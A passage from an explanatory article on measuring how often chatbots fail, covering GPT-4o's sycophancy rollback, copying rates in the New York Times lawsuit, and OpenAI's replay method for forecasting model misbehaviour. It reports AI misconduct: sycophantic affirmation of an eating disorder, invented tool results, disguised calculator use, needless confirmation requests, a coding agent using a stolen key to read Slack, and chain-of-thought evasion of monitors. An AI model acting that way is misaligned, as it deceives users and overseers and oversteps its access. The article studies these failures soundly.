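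The Times concluded that Google was giving tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, so a 10% error rate would produce about 57 million wrong answers an hour if every search produced an AI Overview. Not every search does, and if one in five did, the figure would be about 11 million. The calculation also assumes that people's searches are as hard as Oumi's questions. Even so, an error rate anywhere near 10% would mean that people get wrong answers to ordinary questions as well as to unusual ones, such as those about eating rocks.

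### GPT-4o and the failure that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

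OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested the new model before releasing it. The results of its fixed tests generally looked good, and a small number of real users who compared the new model with the old one seemed to like it. The safety tests concentrated on direct harm by malicious users, and no test that OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the test results and user feedback were good. It later said this was the wrong decision.

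People encountered the flattery while using ChatGPT normally, so provocation would have been a poor explanation, and OpenAI did not blame its users. The company traced the flattery to a combination of changes, including one that rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The trial with real users also relied partly on such ratings, which helped to hide the problem.

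One of the examples that spread came from a user who was deliberately testing ChatGPT. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that the user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. Someone who was really ill could have typed the same words and received the same answer.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a launch over behavioural faults even when trials with users looked good. Before this episode, its safety testing had concentrated on adversarial users, whom companies usually blame after an incident.

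### The New York Times and the rate of copying

A lawsuit has produced much better evidence about frequency than any of these episodes. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and included examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI accuses the newspaper of manipulating prompts to force the copying and says this is "not how people use ChatGPT". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI was still asking the court for the prompts behind the examples.

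The examples could show that ChatGPT was able to copy articles, but measuring how often it did so required users' conversations. The Times and the other news publishers in the case asked for 120 million conversations and accepted 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes these as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI then proposed to search for conversations involving the publishers instead of handing over the whole sample. The court refused, and ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the refusal.

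Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, whose reasoning MediaPost quotes, found the logs relevant to the publishers' claims where they contained copied text, and to OpenAI's defence where they contained "other user activity". Calculating a failure rate requires both kinds of log, because the rate is the number of conversations with copied text divided by the total number of conversations.

The results appear in OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which the company asks the judge to decide the case without a trial.

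| Search or test | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert, 20 million user conversations | Conversations with word-for-word copying | 24 (0.00012%) |
| Experts for the Times and the Daily News group, user conversations | Rate of word-for-word copying | 0.00011% |
| OpenAI's expert, prompts about 710 random articles | Answers with copying | 0 of more than 68,000 |
| OpenAI's expert, adversarial prompts on 19 articles | Average share of the text reproduced | 2.3% |
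| Publishers' experts, more than 250 million prompts | Articles partly reproduced | Under 2.6% |
| The same prompts, counting only those articles | Average share of the text reproduced | Under 4.4% |

OpenAI's claim about ordinary use looks right for word-for-word copying, since the publishers' own experts found similar or lower rates. But the adversarial results are in different units, so dividing 2.6% by 0.00012% doesn't show how much deliberate prompting raises the rate. If the 2.6% applied evenly to the six million articles that the Times lists in the case, it would cover up to about 157,000 of them.

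The publishers dispute the sample, and in July, filing jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), they asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on it. They say OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, and replaced more than a million of the 20 million conversations the publishers had selected because it had deleted them. OpenAI replaced another 731,402 after a processing error. The publishers say the final sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages. They have also argued that people who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall were especially likely to delete their chats. OpenAI replied that the publishers were mischaracterising events and objecting to routine practices, according to *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026).

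The deletions could hide a much higher rate. If a third of all conversations had been deleted, and copying was 100 times as common in those as in the rest, the true rate would be about 0.004%, some 34 times OpenAI's figure but still only one conversation in 25,000. Sampling error matters much less, since the 24 cases put the rate in the sampled population between about 0.00008% and 0.00018%.

Safeguards could also have kept the rate down. *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before it installed a filter against copying. The two sides' experts identified 68 alleged cases in 108 million conversations, apparently the two sets of logs combined (PPC Land, 2026). That is about one in 1.6 million, so copying seems to have been rare even without the filter.

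A low rate doesn't settle the lawsuit. Wang put the number of conversations OpenAI had kept in the tens of billions, and 0.00012% of ten billion is 12,000. The publishers also object to close summaries, which a search for identical wording would miss, and to the copying of articles to train the models, which would have happened even if ChatGPT had never repeated a sentence.

The court has not yet decided between the two accounts. OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all asked for summary judgment on 4 September 2026. The publishers were then holding back their claims about ChatGPT's answers until the court ruled on their complaint about the logs. Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). Later that month, the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) reported that the written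 arguments in a related case brought by authors were complete and that the court would schedule a hearing.

### Which failures become public

The famous screenshots of chatbot failures don't show how many conversations went without one, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. People share answers that are funny or alarming and rarely post routine correct ones, such as a conversion from ounces to grams. Dull failures also get little attention. Microsoft said Bing could become repetitive in long chats, but the chatbot's declaration of love was what made the news.

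Counting public reports can even make the more reliable chatbot look worse. Suppose one chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and gives a shocking answer in one in a million, while another has a million conversations a day and gives one in 100,000. The first gives 100 shocking answers a day and the second gives ten. If users post a tenth of them, the public sees ten failures a day from the first chatbot and one from the second, although the second fails ten times as often per conversation.

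Publicity then changes who uses a chatbot and what they ask it. Once the rocks story had spread, people could search for the same question to see what would happen, much as press coverage of BlenderBot 3's launch brought it visitors with provocative questions. Some widely shared screenshots were also faked, showing failures that never happened.

A single genuine incident still proves that the released product can fail with its safeguards on, just as a successful red-teaming attack proves that a failure is possible. It also shows that the company either missed the problem in testing or, as with GPT-4o, saw signs of it and released the model anyway.

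### When a provoked failure affects other people

A failure that someone provoked deliberately still matters to ordinary users if a sincere person might send the same message, because the chatbot responds to the words regardless of the motive. The invented eating disorder is the clearest example. The glue advice is similar, whatever the people who first shared it were trying to do.

Attackers can also affect other people through the chatbot. Tay's attackers changed what it posted to everyone. The victim may also be someone who never uses the chatbot, such as a person harmed by someone following its instructions. A publisher whose article ChatGPT reproduces has the same complaint whether the reader is a curious subscriber or someone avoiding the paywall, though the amount of money it loses depends on how many readers avoid the paywall this way.

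A company can more reasonably blame provocation when the failure needs input that no ordinary user would write and only the person who wrote it sees the result. Even then, the company should check how much of the provocation was necessary. Microsoft could have asked Bing's chatbot the reporters' questions in a fresh session, and then talked to it about holiday plans for as long as the reporters had talked to it. If the holiday conversation had also gone wrong, Microsoft would have known that length alone could cause the failure.

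## Replaying real conversations through a new model

Before release, a company has no real conversations with a new model, but it can use those with the previous one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes deployment simulation, which gives the new model the openings of past conversations and measures how often its next reply fails. OpenAI had been trying early versions of the method in its system cards since March 2026.

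### How a replay works

Williams and colleagues divide the method into five steps:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting that imitates the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of failure that nobody is tracking yet.
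4. The researchers add any important new kinds to their list and fix the grading instructions for every kind. The share of replies that the grader marks as a given failure is the forecast for that failure.
5. After release, the researchers apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

Suppose a user asked the old model for a spreadsheet formula, tried it, and reported an error. The new model receives that conversation and replies to the user's last message. It may correct the formula, or it may falsely claim to have tested a correction. The user never sees this reply, so a bad one harms nobody.

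Because the draw is random, ordinary and adversarial users appear in their real proportions. If 2% of messages come from people trying to break the chatbot, about 2,000 of every 100,000 sampled messages will come from them, and the overall failure rate will reflect that share. Nobody has to estimate the share, as they would to reweight a benchmark, or work out which users are adversarial. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, by contrast, come from conversations in which earlier models failed, so they leave out nearly all the traffic that models handle well.

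These are the proportions among the old model's users, however, who may not behave like the new model's.

### Forecasting which failures will increase

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of behaviour, including 11 kinds of harmful reply, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. Most of the others were deception, such as claiming to be working in the background.

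The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts in early March, improved the replay after the model's release, and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The revised forecasts came too late for OpenAI to use them in deciding whether to release the model.

A forecast can be useful even if it gets only the direction right, because a company mainly wants to know what is about to get worse. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a failure would become more or less common. It covers the nine kinds of disallowed content for which Challenging Prompts exist. The second and last rows can be calculated from the paper's results for each category.

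| Cases | Replay correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changed by at least 1.5 times, three releases | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Rate changed by less, three releases | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All changes, three releases | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| All changes, GPT-5.4 only | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

Replay predicted large changes much better than Challenging Prompts did, but it was no better on small ones. Small changes matter less, and many may be noise. The comparison is also a little unfair to Challenging Prompts. Three of its six misses on large changes concerned extremism, where it recorded no failures for any model and so predicted no change. In the ten cases where it did predict a direction, it was right in seven and replay was right in nine.

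Published accuracy figures for replay differ. The most prominent, 92%, is the 12 of 13 in the first row. Williams and colleagues also give 84% "across all tracked categories", which adds the deceptive behaviours and the other kinds of harmful reply but, in context, still seems to count only changes of at least 1.5 times. With small changes included, the rate for disallowed content is 20 of 27, or 74%. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulation correctly predicted error trends 92% of the time, without mentioning that this figure covers only large changes.

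That restriction matters because a developer can't know before release which rates will change a lot, only which ones replay predicts will. By the paper's rounded figures, replay predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases, and got the direction right in ten. In one of the two misses, it predicted that GPT-5.2 would help with violent crime less than half as often as GPT-5.1, but the rate rose by about a quarter. Ten out of 12 is still a good record for a small sample, and it is closer to the accuracy a developer could expect from the method.

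### Forecasting the rates

Replay also forecasts how often each failure will occur. OpenAI reports that the median error across the three releases was a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

These results are less impressive than they seem, because failure rates often change little from one model to the next. Forecasting that each rate will stay the same requires no access to the new model. For GPT-5.4, that forecast also has a median error of about 1.5, and its correlation with the real rates is about 0.87, compared with 0.88 for replay. Most of the correlation arises because some failures are much more common than others, which the old rates already show.

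The researchers had registered a formal comparison between replay and the assumption of unchanged rates. Their score penalised a forecast more heavily the less probable it had made the observed number of failures. Replay scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the test did not support the claim that replay is more accurate overall. Replay had the smaller error for eight of the 11 behaviours whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine.

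The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Assisting with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
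| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator and presenting this as a search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the best evidence for replay. Invented tool results became three times as common, and replay forecast the new rate to within 5%. Anyone who relied on the old rate would have missed the increase. The sixth row is nearly as strong evidence against replay, which forecast a large fall in a rate that rose.

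Common behaviours like these two dominate the average score. Without the false facts, replay would have beaten the assumption of unchanged rates, and without the tool results it would have lost by much more. The researchers had also miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of false facts, registering it as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting the error moved replay from slightly ahead on average to slightly behind, but neither difference was statistically significant.

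Replay scored better than rate estimates from Challenging Prompts for six of the nine kinds of disallowed content (p = 0.047). But the researchers had found and fixed an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat this result as confirmation. The forecasts made before the release scored better on seven of the nine, but that advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

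For safety decisions, the direction of the errors matters as well as their size. Replay underestimated GPT-5.4's real rate for eight of the 11 kinds of harmful reply. In the model's system card, OpenAI had estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its harassment policy, which implies about 47 violations per 100,000. It expected the real rate to be lower because other safeguards would stop some violations. Williams and colleagues later measured a rate of 63.4 per 100,000. Their revised forecast of 36.5 was further off than the published one, though the figures may not be strictly comparable because the procedure changed.

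### Calculator hacking

The last row of the table covers calculator hacking, OpenAI's name for the behaviour that first appeared with GPT-5.1 and that existing tests weren't designed to catch.

This case shows both the main promise of replay and its worst failure. Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5 conversations through GPT-5.1, and their automated audit of the replies found calculator hacking. OpenAI could therefore have learned of it before release, even though the conversations came from GPT-5, which didn't do it. Ordinary questions triggered it, so nobody had to guess that it might exist and write a test for it.

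The researchers already knew about the behaviour when they ran this audit, and they call the evidence limited. Calculator hacking was also easier to find than a rarer failure would have been. It was the most frequent misaligned behaviour that OpenAI measured in GPT-5.1, so even a small sample would have contained many examples.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers were already tracking calculator hacking, so they only had to forecast its rate. They predicted from replay that it would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A company that relied on this forecast would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

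### Imperfect replay and changed prompts

A forecast can be wrong because the replay doesn't reproduce the real product, or because users send the new model different messages. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by running a second replay after release, this time using GPT-5.4's own conversations. Write r(X) for the new model's real failure rate, r(X→Y) for its rate when it replays the old model's conversations, and r(X→X) for its rate when it replays its own. Then

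r(X→Y) / r(X) = [r(X→X) / r(X)] × [r(X→Y) / r(X→X)]

The left side is the total error. The first factor on the right is the error from imperfect replay, because only the setting differs. The second is the error from changed conversations, because only the conversations differ.

The errors can partly cancel. Suppose the real rate is 40 per 100,000. Replaying the new model's own conversations gives 20, because a search tool works differently in the replay, and replaying the old conversations gives 30. The replay lowers the rate by a factor of 2, but using the old conversations raises it by a factor of 1.5, so the forecast of 30 is too low by a factor of only 1.33. A forecast can therefore be accurate even if the replay is unrealistic.

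For GPT-5.4, imperfect replay caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, this means that imperfect replay alone made the forecast too low by a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the replay was imperfect mainly because they generated replies through different software from the live product, a problem they have since corrected.

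This is encouraging for OpenAI, because engineers can improve a replay more easily than they can predict what users will do. Progress since then has been hard to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) still called the procedure experimental and warned of "sometimes significant biases". Removing personal details from the conversations may have contributed to the bias by leading the grader to mistake some accurate replies for fabrications.

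By July, the median replay error had fallen to a factor of 1.2, according to the card for GPT-5.6. OpenAI measured this by replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations through GPT-5.5, so the figure doesn't include error from changed prompts. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the procedure had changed too much. Improving a method between forecasts is reasonable, but if the company does so every time, it will never build a record of forecasts that anyone can check.

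For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared two replays, one with the new model and one with GPT-5.5, so that any bias common to both would largely cancel out. The evidence for the forecast rise in sexual content, and for a fall in bad replies about mental health, is weaker than it looks because OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for testing several categories at once. With ten categories, that threshold would produce about one false positive on average even if nothing had changed.

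The conversations also change over time. Williams and colleagues found that the typical failure rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was adjusting its standing instructions during those weeks. They sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have given better forecasts.

### WildChat as a public substitute

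Only OpenAI can replay its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could use public ones instead. They took 100,000 random conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and had each of three GPT-5-series models write a new final reply. Forecasts based on these replays were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

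The forecasts were more accurate than one might expect from conversations that were two or three years old and that people had agreed to make public, but some were very far off. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ran the replay on five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An auditor whose replay gives 10 failures per 100,000 replies can therefore be fairly confident only that the real rate is between about 1 and 110 per 100,000. That is enough to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but not to tell whether a new model is slightly safer than the last.

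Replaying WildChat conversations through GPT-5.1 revealed calculator hacking about as often as it occurred in real use. This is useful to auditors because it shows that ordinary questions from 2023 can trigger a new failure that users of WildChat's older models could not have encountered.

WildChat generally did much worse on behaviours that involve tools or long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for six such behaviours than for the rest. That ratio is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight deceptive and similar behaviours, so a few extreme cases may account for much of it. WildChat does worse on these behaviours because its users rarely ask for long pieces of work, which gives a model few chances to misreport the results. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist only of a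 greeting.

Outside auditors also lack access to the model's chain of thought, which OpenAI's grader uses to detect deception. In tests by Williams and colleagues, the average error for the deceptive and similar behaviours rose from 2.5 to 3.1 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error for one behaviour, concealed uncertainty, roughly tripled. This makes sense, since a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model was uncertain.

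Public collections of conversations also let researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes situations, and the 11 models in both rankings appeared in almost the same order. The researchers are unsure whether this means ordinary conversations reveal how models behave when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults.

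They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Using OpenAI's o3 as the judge hardly changed the order, but both judges could share that preference. The agreement with Petri's ranking is better evidence against serious bias, because it came from another company. A judge from a third developer would be a simple further check.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other services hundreds of times in one task. An unreleased model can't safely do this on live systems during a replay, because it might cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model invent the result of each action. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

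The second model invented more realistic responses when it had the original task record, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A judge model compared one real and one simulated continuation of each task and had to identify the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the second model lacked these aids and 49.5% when it had them, where 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell the difference.

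OpenAI later used the method on 54,218 internal coding tasks to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, the kind a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's runs (0.06%) and 73 of Sol's (0.13%). In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The difference in rates is too large to be chance, but both rates are low.

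These replays were less convincing than the earlier ones. The judge picked Astra's simulated continuation as real 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI gives less weight to the comparison with the original traffic because several models produced it. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Awareness is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, unless Astra often recognised the replay without writing so.

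Another problem is that the monitor judges misbehaviour partly from the model's chain of thought. In the same system card, OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Deleting files without permission would leave evidence outside the chain of thought, but a false claim about finished work might not.

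### Single replies and users who adapt

A replay produces only one reply. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating further turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts, which is plausible for failures that a grader can see in a single message. But we can't tell from a per-reply failure rate how many conversations will go wrong, or whether a user's false belief will grow as the chatbot keeps agreeing with it over an evening.

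The opening of each conversation also contains the old model's replies. The new model might have asked a useful question at the start and prevented a misunderstanding in the fourth message. The comparison between GPT-5.2's conversations and GPT-5.4's includes this effect, and the resulting errors were at most about a factor of 2.5. But those two models were fairly similar, and the researchers warn that the method may not work as well after a major change in a model's abilities.

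Adversarial users are especially likely to change their behaviour. Replay includes them in their past proportions and with the attacks they tried on the old model, but they will write new ones once they see how the new model refuses. The real rates for GPT-5.4 came from the second and third weeks after its release, so the check against those rates would have missed any jailbreak that spread later. A company still needs red teaming to learn what a determined person could do with the new model.

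### Missing traffic and rare failures

The "real proportions" also come only from conversations that OpenAI was able to use, which excluded temporary chats and some other traffic. People with something to hide have a reason to use temporary chats, so adversarial users may be more common in the missing conversations, and the overall failure rate may be higher than the replay shows. The check after release wouldn't detect this error because it leaves out the same conversations.

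Replays can miss rare failures because the sample is too small. OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million, and an audit would then have to recognise a single example. OpenAI therefore describes replay as an addition to red teaming and hard tests. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards.

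Unknown kinds of failure must be more common to be detected. After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. Williams and colleagues conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. This assumes that the audit would catch every new kind with at least ten examples in the sample, which they did not test directly. Even if it would, a failure just below that rate would occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion replies.

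### The company's data and grader

OpenAI supplied the conversations, the models, the grader and the researchers for these tests. Using the same grader before and after release also hides the grader's mistakes. A grader that misses half of all harassment will miss about half in both the replay and real traffic, so the forecast will look accurate even though both measured rates are about half the true rates. Having people grade a random sample of the replies would reveal such an error.

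No independent team appears to have replicated OpenAI's forecasts since June 2026, and only another large chatbot company would have the private traffic to do so. In the closest related work, *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer service agents in simulations before deployment. The simulations caught failed tool calls and a faulty software configuration. But Nubank used simulated customers and synthetic tool responses, and it values the method for helping developers make decisions rather than for reproducing real use exactly. The paper therefore provides no evidence on whether OpenAI's forecasts are accurate.

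Outsiders can already repeat the WildChat replays, but they need a company's real failure rates to check the results. A developer could publish those rates. It could also register its forecasts before each release and keep the procedure unchanged until it has checked them, which OpenAI did not manage for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.
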